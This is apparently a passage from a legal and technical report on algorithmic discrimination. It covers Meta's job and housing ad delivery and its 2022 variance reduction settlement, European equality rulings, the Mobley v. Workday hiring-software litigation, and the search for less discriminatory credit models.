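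An algorithm that considered only qualifications should have shown both ads in a pair to about the same proportion of women. The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with a new audience each time. In all nine Facebook comparisons, the ad for the employer or industry with more women reached a significantly higher proportion of women. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant difference, and the difference in the ninth was barely significant.

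The design controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an Instacart ad, in which case Facebook's predictions were accurate, just as the health score's predictions of cost were. But the likelihood of clicking on an ad doesn't measure ability to do the job, so under *Griggs* accurate click predictions would be a weak defence for an employer.

The first Facebook ads used the "conversion" objective, which directs Facebook to find people likely to take an action such as applying. When the researchers switched to "reach", which directs Facebook to show the ad to as many people as possible, the gaps narrowed but remained significant in seven of nine comparisons. Advertisers who choose conversion have at least asked Facebook to look for likely responders, perhaps without realising what would follow, but those who choose reach have not. Imana and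 colleagues conclude that Facebook is responsible for any discrimination that remains under reach.

The campaign group Global Witness found similar patterns outside the United States when it advertised real jobs in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the people who saw ads for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw ads for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher. If equal numbers of men and women were eligible to see the mechanic ads, a woman was about a tenth as likely as a man to see one. These tests did not pair jobs by qualification, so they are weaker evidence of the cause than the 2021 audit, but they cover more countries and led to the two European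 rulings described below.

### The 2022 settlement and its variance reduction system

HUD's charge ended in a settlement. On June 21, 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and filed the agreed terms the same day. According to the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing and the court made no finding of liability. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty then available under the Act (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*). The agreement covered only housing ads, but Meta said it would also apply the remedy to job and credit ads.

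That remedy was a "variance reduction system", which compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. For each group *g*, Meta calculates *e*, the group's share of all the ads that the eligible audience saw in the past 30 days, and *d*, its share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ Σ |*e*_g − *d*_g|

The variance is the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for an ad's actual audience to match its eligible audience. If men and women each make up half the eligible audience, an ad that gets 60% of its views from women has a variance of 10%, and a job ad that gets 90% of its views from men has a variance of 40%. When the system detects a gap, it raises or lowers the ad's bids to reach more of the group that is seeing too little of it. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates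 race from surnames and zip codes.

The two sides agreed on how many housing ads had to stay within each limit. These are the targets for ads with at least 1,000 views:

| Measure | Share of ads with variance of 10% or less | Share of ads with variance of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 91.7% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race | 81.0% | 61.0% |

An outside reviewer checked compliance every four months. It worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own, so it could check Meta's arithmetic but had few ways to check the data.

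In the 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues tested the system themselves by placing the same ads twice and declaring one copy as a housing ad, which switched the system on. They used ads for other things, such as golf and a hair product, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15, so the system worked by the settlement's own measure.

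The system also made the ads less effective. Across 36 comparisons of race and sex, the ads reached an average of 9.8% fewer people with the system on, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. For the hair product, which Facebook would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women, the gap narrowed, but in four of six comparisons both groups saw the ad less, so the group that had been missing out did not benefit.

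The settlement permitted this because it set targets for the distribution of views rather than the number of people reached. An ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance by sex. The targets also counted every ad equally, however large its audience. Among about 33,000 political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all views. Meta could therefore have met the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, though the study does not show that it did.

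Meta's voluntary extension of the system to job ads seems to have had much less effect than the system had on housing ads. When the researchers declared a hair product ad as housing, about 43–44% of the people who saw it were Black, close to the estimated eligible share of 42%. When they declared it as employment or credit, the share was 55–60%, compared with 60–65% with the system off. They tested only one ad on three audiences, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Meta had no agreed target for job ads, and the reviewer checked only housing ads.

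The study also tested a simpler method, dividing the budget equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women and running a separate campaign for each. For the same money, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. In that sense it is a less discriminatory alternative, and it weakens any claim that fairer delivery must reach fewer people. However, it openly sorts people by race and sex, which could expose whoever uses it to a claim of disparate treatment. Meta's system keeps individuals' race and sex out of its bidding decisions, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the end effect is the same as if it used those characteristics directly. A critic who objects to race-conscious decisions could therefore object to either method.

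Court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The agreement bound Meta only during its term, so Meta's duty to run the system ended on that date unless the parties extended it. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running. The Justice Department is unlikely to demand a replacement, since its policy is now to oppose liability for unintended effects.

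### The Dutch and French rulings

In Europe, equality bodies have applied indirect discrimination law to job ads. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued opinion 2025-17 in a case that Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann had brought against Meta's Irish subsidiary. The Institute held that showing job ads to Facebook users is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, and that Meta, as the provider, must not discriminate in how it delivers the ads.

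According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the claimants, Global Witness's tests established a presumption of indirect discrimination, although the group had no access to Meta's code or data. The burden of proof then shifted to Meta to rebut it. The Institute held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it, and that Meta had not shown that it did so. The presumption stood even though advertisers had not asked for a skewed audience and the claimants couldn't explain how the algorithm worked.

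CNN's report by Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, quotes the Institute's finding that Meta acknowledged that gender can be one of the algorithm's inputs and "has not refuted that this data point can promote stereotyping". The Institute called this indirect discrimination, which requires an apparently neutral practice. An algorithm that uses a person's gender to decide which jobs to show is arguably not neutral, but the claimants did not need to settle this because they won on the algorithm's effects.

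The French equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. Global Witness had brought that case with two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The presumption of discrimination again seems to have come from who saw the ads. Kumararajah's *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* reports that the watchdog relied on evidence that ads for mechanic jobs went almost exclusively to men and ads for preschool teaching jobs mainly to women. Once such evidence raises a presumption, the company has to show that the difference has an objective justification unrelated to sex. The watchdog found indirect discrimination, so it evidently concluded that Meta had not shown this. It found that the system treats users "differently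 because of their gender", as quoted in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. It gave Meta three months to set out corrective measures.

Meta rejected the French decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, and declined to comment to CNN on the Dutch one. In a 2023 statement, it said that it does not allow advertisers to target job ads by gender and that it was working with outside experts on algorithmic fairness. The targeting ban limits advertisers' choices, but both rulings concern what Meta does after advertisers have made them.

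The Dutch Institute can only issue opinions and the French watchdog can only issue recommendations, so neither ruling legally requires Meta to change its algorithm. The claimants could go to court, and a Dutch court would have to consider the Institute's findings, Dotto reports. The rulings are more immediately useful to future claimants, who now have two examples of an equality body treating test ads as sufficient evidence to require an explanation from a platform.

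### Who is responsible when the advertiser requested no skew

An employer's choice of image, budget and objective can affect who sees its ad. Facebook's reports also break down the audience by sex, so an employer can check whether women are seeing the ad. If hardly any are, it can switch to the reach objective, raise its budget or advertise elsewhere. An employer that notices the problem and does nothing bears some responsibility for the applicants it loses.

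But the advertiser has limited power to correct the problem. It can't see the predictions or bids, and the reports don't show race. It also can't aim a second campaign at the women the first one missed, because Meta bars advertisers from targeting job ads by gender in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories. The ban prevents employers from deliberately excluding women, but it also leaves Meta as the only party that can directly rebalance delivery.

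Meta's responsibility for job ads under US employment law is less clear. Imana and colleagues note in their 2021 audit that Title VII may not cover advertising platforms. Meta could also argue that an advertiser who chose the conversion objective requested the result, and that federal law protects platforms from liability for other people's content. The section on social media feeds covers this second defence. However, Meta determines how the conversion objective works, and it knows which ads offer jobs because advertisers must declare them.

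A case in Washington, D.C., tests these arguments on college ads, which Meta delivers by the same kind of auction. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, filed its *Complaint* on February 11, 2025, alleging that Meta steers for-profit colleges' ads disproportionately to Black users and public colleges' ads disproportionately to white users. The case relies on the District's human rights and consumer protection laws, so the federal retreat from disparate impact does not directly affect it.

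On July 24, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case. *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* sets out the allegation that advertisers help choose the target audience but Meta "acts alone" in deciding who receives an ad. Williams held that the use of the delivery algorithm was a specific enough practice to support a disparate impact claim. She also rejected Meta's immunity defence at this stage because the alleged harm came from Meta's steering of the ads, not from what the colleges wrote in them.

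Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, by a former employee of the organisation leading the lawsuit, presents the decision as a model for using state law against algorithmic discrimination. The decision is a useful model for the early stage of a case, but a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the allegations are true. Williams allowed both claims to proceed and gave Meta until August 14, 2025, to file its answer. She did not find that Meta discriminates, and the Equal Rights Center still had to prove that the skew exists and that Meta's algorithm causes it.

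## Workday's hiring software and the liability of its maker

Many employers use another company's software to score and sort job applicants. Workday sells software of this kind, and in *Mobley v. Workday* rejected applicants are suing it rather than the employers that turned them down. Federal employment statutes apply mainly to employers, so the applicants first had to persuade a court that a software maker can count as one. They have succeeded so far, but no court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

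### Derek Mobley's complaint

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform, and that none had hired him. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, had much the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no recruiter had read his application.

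The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. He had not alleged whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). The parties still dispute which the tools applied. The amended complaint alleged that Workday's software learned from biased data and itself recommends some applicants and rejects others.

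In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to go ahead. She compared Mobley's record to one employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants like him. That was enough at this stage, but it would be weak evidence at trial. If every application had a 3% chance of success, about 5% of people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so among millions of applicants many would have such a record by chance. All the applications also came from one man with one career history, so we can't use them to separate the effect of his age or race from that of anything else on his CV.

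Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had held that awareness of a harmful effect does not amount to intent. Under that rule, a developer does not discriminate intentionally merely by selling a product whose skew it foresees.

### How past hiring choices become scores

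One of the tools in the case, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills from a job posting and an application, then rates the match for the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Mobley also challenged the Workday Assessment Connector, alleging that it detects when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. Workday says the connector only links its customers to other companies' tools.

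In a tool like the one Mobley describes, the target variable is the recruiter's past decision. Suppose a company's recruiters used to interview 30% of qualified applicants under 40 and 20% of equally qualified applicants over 40. A model trained to predict interviews, with graduation years among its inputs, will score the younger group at 0.30 and the older group at 0.20, even though no one has told it to consider age. If the company then interviews everyone who scores above 0.25, it will interview all of the younger applicants and none of the older ones. If it retrains the model on those decisions, the model will predict that no one over 40 gets an interview.

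Kim (2017) explains in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* why this kind of error is unlikely to correct itself. When a bank's software wrongly flags a purchase as fraud, the customer complains and the bank can improve the software. An employer will also find out if it hires a weak applicant, but it never sees the work of the people it rejected, so it has no record of the good ones it missed.

Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". If so, the tools are facially neutral. But leaving out a protected characteristic can create a skew, as it did in the disease-risk score that underestimated Black patients' risk. In one of Kim's examples, military service is associated with better job performance among Black workers and slightly worse performance among white workers. If most of the data comes from white workers,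 a model that ignores race will count service against all applicants, including Black veterans, for whom it predicts better performance.

Nobody has shown that Workday's products work this way. A tool that only compares two lists of skills doesn't need to learn from past hiring, but it could still disadvantage people who describe the same skill in different words. The section on language models covers systems that read CVs more freely.

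### Why a vendor can be an employer's agent

Title VII has no separate provision for developers, but Lin found that they can fall within its definition of an employer, which includes "any agent of" an employer. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) use the same words.

Lin relied on rulings by appeals courts in other regions, which had held outside companies liable as agents when employers delegated traditional employer functions to them. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance & Annuity Association* (1982), for example, a benefits administrator was liable because it calculated pensions from mortality tables that gave men higher payments. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated two such functions to its software, rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview. It did not matter that software did the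 work, because courts had looked at which function the employer delegated, not at how the agent carried it out. Otherwise, she wrote, the administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less.

At the hearing, the judge asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that deliberately sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who buy it don't know it does this. The lawyer acknowledged that no one could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. If the vendor were exempt too, no one would be liable for the deliberate exclusion.

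Workday argued that "any agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit had refused to hold individual supervisors personally liable under the same wording. Lin ruled that Workday had raised the argument too late and that it was wrong anyway. The *Miller* court wanted to spare people with limited resources from liability, and it expected employers to control their own supervisors. Neither reason applies to a large company whose customers do not control its algorithms. Her reading of *Miller* is fair, but the Ninth Circuit had not ruled on outside agents when she wrote, and it could still disagree with her.

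Mobley's other theory, that Workday is an "employment agency", failed. The EEOC had supported it in a friend-of-the-court brief, according to Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. The brief cited guidance on AI and adverse impact that the EEOC has since deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The statutes define an employment agency as a business that regularly procures workers for employers or, under Title VII and the ADA, jobs for workers. Lin took "procure" to mean "find". Mobley had found the jobs himself, and Workday became involved only when he applied, so screening him did not make it an employment agency.

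Lin also explained which software companies are not agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Nor is the company whose email program delivers the rejections. Workday's tools are different because, according to Mobley, they help make the hiring decision.

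The distinction is clear when the employer writes the rule, as with the spreadsheet, or when the vendor trains one model and sells it to everyone. It is less clear when the vendor trains a separate model on each customer's past decisions. The customer supplies the preferences, but the vendor chose resemblance to past decisions as the training objective, and the customer may not realise that its own habits are the standard. That vendor has done more than the maker of a spreadsheet. Workday may still argue that its tools only carry out employers' preferences, and Lin has left that argument for a later stage.

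Making the vendor liable does not release the employer. Lin quoted the Supreme Court's statement that an employer can't avoid its responsibilities by delegating a discriminatory program. Because Mobley sued only Workday and did not allege that any particular employer discriminated, he lost a claim under California law that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination. The section on credit and tenant scores covers a similar dispute over vendors in housing.

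### One scoring system, many employers

A single applicant would struggle to prove a statistical disparity, so it matters a great deal whether applicants can sue together. In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 16, 2025), Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. It covers applicants aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend.

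The statute requires members of a collective to be "similarly situated", and Workday argued that people who had applied for different jobs at different companies were not. Lin held that they had all faced one "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI recommendation system. Whether that system disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them. Customers can switch the AI features off, but the collective is defined to exclude people who applied to employers that did so. Some employers might show no disparity, but Lin noted that this is true of nearly every large disparate impact case, including one about promotions at Costco in which some regions showed no discrimination.

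Workday also objected that many applicants were unqualified. Lin answered that the injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can suffer even if they were unlikely to get the job. Qualifications might still affect who can claim damages. Workday also warned that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through the platform in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might receive notice of the case. Lin replied that "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

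Even if the system is treated as one practice, adding up its results across employers can be misleading. Suppose the software recommends half of all applicants to one employer and a tenth of all applicants to another, regardless of age. The first employer has 900 applicants under 40 and 100 over 40, and the second has the reverse. In total, the software recommends 460 of the 1,000 younger applicants (46%) and 140 of the 1,000 older ones (14%). The adverse impact ratio is 0.30, far below four-fifths, although the software treated older and younger applicants to each employer alike. A sound analysis would compare older and younger applicants for the same job and then combine the comparisons. This analysis would still be common proof, but it requires data on each job.

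The 2025 ruling applied a low standard, close to whether the allegations were plausible, and its only direct effect was that applicants received notice of the case. Workday could still ask Lin to break up the collective once both sides had gathered evidence.

### The rulings of 2026 and the hearing in March 2027

In January, *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) recorded evidence that the applicants' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". They had sent no subpoenas to Workday's customers, though they had had a customer list since October, and had apparently left whole volumes of documents unopened for months. Because the EEOC is retreating from disparate impact, private lawyers have to do this work, and they may lack the staff for a case of this size.

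On March 6 Lin confirmed that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA. Two federal appeals courts had held that applicants cannot, and Workday pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to amend the Act to cover them. Lin replied that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments based on failed bills, HR Dive reports. She was also persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that the Act covers applicants. By early July she had refused to let Workday take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit, according to the case summaries in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

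On June 22 she ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its headquarters in the state. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Because of the California ruling, a state claim could survive even if the federal disparate impact theory fails.

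At the start of June, a federal judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. Later that month the company told reporters that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". The applicants can't check this claim. Workday would probably have to disclose the tests if it relied on them at trial, but for now the applicants have to build their own statistics from whatever other data they can get.

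On November 10 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the applicants' request for nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that the case now involves three features that two companies built and trained on different data: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective. It adds that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide for each job whether Workday acted as an agent.

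Workday's evidence includes statements from the applicants, who describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software didn't screen out older people. People joined this case because employers had rejected them, so they would report rejections from both kinds of employer whether or not the software was biased. A more useful test would measure the gap between older and younger applicants' success, and check whether it was wider at employers with the features on than at employers with them off.

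Such a comparison needs applicants' ages. Workday says that the data the applicants obtained contains no ages, and that their expert therefore did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation years as a substitute. If the applicants can't produce some analysis of this kind, they are likely to fail the first step of the test, which comes before the question of business necessity. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

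### When the only evidence is correlation

If the applicants do prove a disparity, someone will have to justify the scores, and the obvious way is to show that high scorers become better workers. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a correlation with job performance generally counts if it is statistically significant at the 0.05 level. A vendor with plenty of data can easily meet that standard. Among 10,000 workers, a correlation of 0.03 is significant, at about three standard errors from zero, even though the score explains less than 0.1% of the variation in performance. The guidelines also consider other factors, but a court that looked only at significance would approve scores that barely predict performance.

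Kim objects to the standard itself. Traditional tests began with a theory about which abilities a job needs, and a correlation was some evidence that the theory was right. A data-mined model begins with the correlations, so it is circular to ask whether it correlates with the job. Some correlations are also coincidences, such as one study's finding that people who "liked" curly fries on Facebook were more intelligent. An employer that relied on this pattern would keep rejecting people after it had faded, and if the pattern differed by race, the employer would reject some racial groups more often than others.

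Engineers can catch many coincidences by testing a model on records that it did not learn from. But this does not catch a fault that runs through all the records, such as biased ratings or the absence of everyone the employer never hired. Kim would therefore make the employer prove that neither the data nor the design of the model is biasing the results. Claimants could not realistically check this themselves, because they would need the training data and the model, which the maker is likely to call trade secrets. Kim would not let a correlation justify a model that nobody can interpret.

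Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, ask what should happen when the data is sound and the target variable is a good one. They wrote their answer as the opinion of a fictional court in a city of talking animals, where a police department hires by a model that never sees an applicant's species but almost always prefers carnivores. These are the four officers who represent the department's records:

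| Officer | Diet | Actual performance | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The correlation between prediction and performance is a respectable-looking 0.45, but the model only infers what each officer eats and predicts the average for that group, which is 150 for the two carnivores and 100 for the two herbivores. With its cut-off of 120, the department would hire Bert and reject Charles, who is better at the job. An employer that openly hired by diet would get the same results and break the law.

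Grimmelmann and Westreich conclude that once claimants have shown a disparate impact, the defendant must explain why the facts its model uses relate to the job. A police department can easily explain the use of speed over 100 metres, since officers chase suspects. An applicant's favourite song is harder to explain, but the department could try to show, for example, that people who like fast music exercise more. A defendant may keep its model secret, but then it can't use the model's accuracy as a defence. The burden falls on the party best placed to study the model, and an employer gains nothing by not examining it.

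The opposing view is that predicting job performance is enough to justify a model. The fictional appeals court held that a significant correlation with job performance establishes business necessity, and that claimants must then find a better model. The higher court reversed that decision, but Barocas and Selbst think current law leads to roughly the same result. There are good reasons for this view. An employer has a legitimate interest in hiring people who will do well, whether or not it understands why they do well. Human recruiters often can't give the true reasons for their choices either, and, as Kim accepts, the model's biases should be compared with theirs. A duty to explain why a factor predicts performance may also reward invention, because a clever lawyer can make up a plausible story for almost any factor.

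These points count against requiring a full causal account in every case. They are much weaker against the simpler requirement that the score predict performance among older workers and among younger workers taken separately. The model in the table would fail that requirement because it can't tell Bert from Denise. The contrary view is also no defence of a tool trained on recruiters' past choices, because such a tool predicts those choices rather than performance.

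### Whose necessity counts

Title VII requires a practice to be "job related for the position in question", and a vendor has no position to fill. Its reasons for selling one model to thousands of customers, such as lower costs, are unrelated to any job. The relevant need must therefore be the employer's, even when the vendor is the defendant. A score that predicts good work in a warehouse might not predict good work in accounting, so a vendor that sold it for both would need evidence for each.

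The vendor is nevertheless better placed to produce the evidence. It knows how it built the model and can compare results across customers, whereas a single employer may have hired too few people to learn anything from its own results. Kim left open whether vendors are liable, and expected employers facing lawsuits to put pressure on vendors. A large customer can do this by demanding a validation study, but a small one will probably have to accept what the vendor tells it.

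Kim would also let an employer defend itself by showing that its whole hiring process has no unequal effect, although the Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Connecticut v. Teal*. Kim argues that liability for every step discourages employers from examining their own methods. The defence would help an employer whose recruiters notice a skewed score and correct for it. It would help the vendor less, because its other customers may not correct for the same score.

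Necessity also affects whether applicants can sue together. If Workday had to justify its scores for each job, the trial could break up into thousands of small disputes. In 2025 Lin held that defences particular to individual applicants did not prevent preliminary certification, but she will have to examine the differences between applicants more closely in March 2027. The defence is also easier to meet for the age claim. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) the Supreme Court held that an employer accused of disparate impact under the ADEA need only have relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and need not rule out less harmful methods. Even if the applicants prove a disparity, Workday could still win by persuading a jury that matching skills to job postings is reasonable. Some states have their own rules for hiring tools, which the section on Colorado's AI law covers.

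## Credit and tenant scores: the search for a less discriminatory model

A lender can often show that its credit score predicts repayment, which is usually enough to prove business necessity. The rejected borrower then has to show that another score would have served the lender as well with a smaller unequal effect. Computer scientists have found that such scores are common, but companies rarely find them without looking. US regulators had begun telling lenders to search for them, but in 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules for consumer lending, reversed course and removed liability for unequal effects from its main credit regulation.

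### Many models with the same accuracy

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that most prediction problems have many models that perform about equally well but decide differently about individuals, a situation known as model multiplicity. A change made for fairness therefore need not reduce accuracy, though people often assume that it must because they think each problem has one best model.

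Suppose the best possible model misjudges one of ten loan applicants. There could be ten equally accurate models, each wrong about a different person. With 100 applicants and ten errors, there are about 17 trillion ways to distribute the errors. If a model's errors fall mostly on creditworthy people from one group, that group will get fewer loans than it would from an equally accurate model whose errors fall elsewhere.

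Engineers choose among these models without noticing when they decide which outcome to predict, which records to use, which facts to include and how many times the model should go through the data. Black and colleagues compare the process to a tree with a finished model at the tip of each branch. A team that measures only accuracy will follow one branch, so it will find a model with a small gap between groups only by luck. Black and colleagues also describe an experiment on a score used in criminal justice. By varying a single stage of the process, researchers found models within 1% of the original's accuracy that reduced the racial gap in selection rates by more than 10%.

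Multiplicity only lets developers redistribute errors, so they have little to redistribute when a model makes few errors. With unlimited data, there would be a single best model. Black and colleagues reply that the models companies use for hiring and lending are usually far from perfect.

### Two models with 185 errors each

Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 300 would repay a loan, and in group B, 225 would. The lender uses Model 1, and a claimant proposes Model 2.

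| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 180 | 280 | 210 |
| Approved, would repay | 260 | 150 | 245 | 170 |
| Approved, would default | 40 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 40 | 75 | 55 | 55 |
| Total errors | 80 | 105 | 90 | 95 |

Each model makes 185 errors on 1,000 people, an accuracy of 81.5%. Model 1 approves 60% of group A and 36% of group B, for an adverse impact ratio of 0.60. Model 2 approves 56% and 42%, for a ratio of 0.75. Model 2's ratio is still below four-fifths, but it matches the ratio of the shares of each group who would repay (225 / 300 = 0.75).

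The lender can still object that accuracy is the wrong measure. Model 2 approves five more good loans than Model 1 (415 versus 410) and five more bad ones (75 versus 70), so it is more profitable only if a good loan earns more than a bad loan loses, which is unusual in lending. If a good loan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $3,000, the lender makes $200,000 with Model 1 and $190,000 with Model 2. If a bad loan loses $5,000, it makes $60,000 with Model 1 and $40,000 with Model 2, so switching to the equally accurate Model 2 would reduce its profit by a third.

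The strength of this objection depends on the lender's goal. Black and colleagues judge performance by whatever the developer trained the model to optimise, as long as that suits the context. A lender that chose Model 1 for its accuracy can't easily say later that accuracy didn't matter, but one that trained for profit from the start could. Even then, the claimant could ask whether a slightly higher cut-off would remove Model 2's extra bad loans without losing most of the gain for group B.

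The difference may also be due to chance. Among applicants who would default, Model 2 approves five fewer in group A and ten more in group B. The net increase of five is at most 1.3 standard errors from zero, so it might reverse among the next thousand applicants. A lender with records of a million loans could determine whether the difference is real, but a claimant with a small sample could not.

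Model 2 also rejects at least 15 creditworthy people in group A whom Model 1 would have approved. They have a real complaint, but so do the creditworthy people in group B whom Model 1 rejects. The section on Colorado's AI law covers whether the lender may consider group effects when choosing between the two models.

### The case for a duty to search

Black and colleagues conclude that companies should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models in employment, housing and credit before they use a model that has unequal effects. Developers already build and compare many candidate models to improve accuracy, so they could compare the gaps between groups at the same time. If a rule makes rejected applicants find the alternative, the outcome depends mainly on their resources, and they usually have neither the data to measure the gap nor the computing power to build a rival model.

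Black and colleagues propose two ways to establish a duty to search for less discriminatory models. Legislators could write it into new rules for algorithms, or courts could treat a reasonable search as part of the business necessity defence. The second would move part of the claimant's burden to the defendant. Black and colleagues point to appeals court decisions from the 1970s that required an employer proving necessity to show that no acceptable alternative was available. But no court had ruled on a duty to search for models when they wrote.

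Their reading is harder to defend in employment law, because Congress required in 1991 that the complaining party demonstrate the alternative. It had better support in credit law. Until July 2026, the official interpretation of the federal credit regulation, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), excused a practice with unequal effects only if it met a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory method could reasonably meet as well. A lender that has never looked for such a method will struggle to show that none exists. However, the interpretation also referred to the burdens of proof in employment law, so a lender could have argued that the borrower still had to find the alternative.

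In a reasonable search, as Black and colleagues describe it, the developer would first collect or estimate applicants' demographic data and test the model for unequal effects. It would then try other designs, adopt any equally good model with a smaller gap between groups and record why it stopped looking. It would use the demographic data only to test finished models. The effort required would depend on the cost, industry practice and the size of the gap.

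The duty suits a company that trains its own model. A lender that buys a score can compare vendors or demand evidence of a search, but it can't try alternatives within a training process it doesn't control. Black and colleagues apply the duty to companies that develop or use models, and divide the work between them largely according to what is reasonable.

### Why a court can't just compare test results

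*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows why a court can't determine which model does better by running both on the same data. The court could measure accuracy on the lender's old records, which show who repaid, but not on recent applicants, because repayment takes years and nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It could still measure the gap in approval rates between groups of recent applicants.

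A claimant could then propose a rule that approves people in the old records who repaid, rejects those who did not, and approves every recent applicant. As long as no two applicants are identical, this rule has perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap between groups among the recent applicants. But it is useless because it does not predict who will repay.

A judge would reject such an obvious trick, but there is no clear line between it and ordinary machine learning. A nearest-neighbour model, which gives each applicant the outcome of the most similar past case, is also perfect on the records it learned from. Engineers guard against this by testing models on records not used for training. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court has no such records when it evaluates a claimant's proposal. It has to judge how the model would perform on future applicants, partly by asking whether the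 proposal is reasonable and not much more complicated than the model it would replace. Experts may disagree about that, but a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model would let claimants prove that one exists in almost every case.

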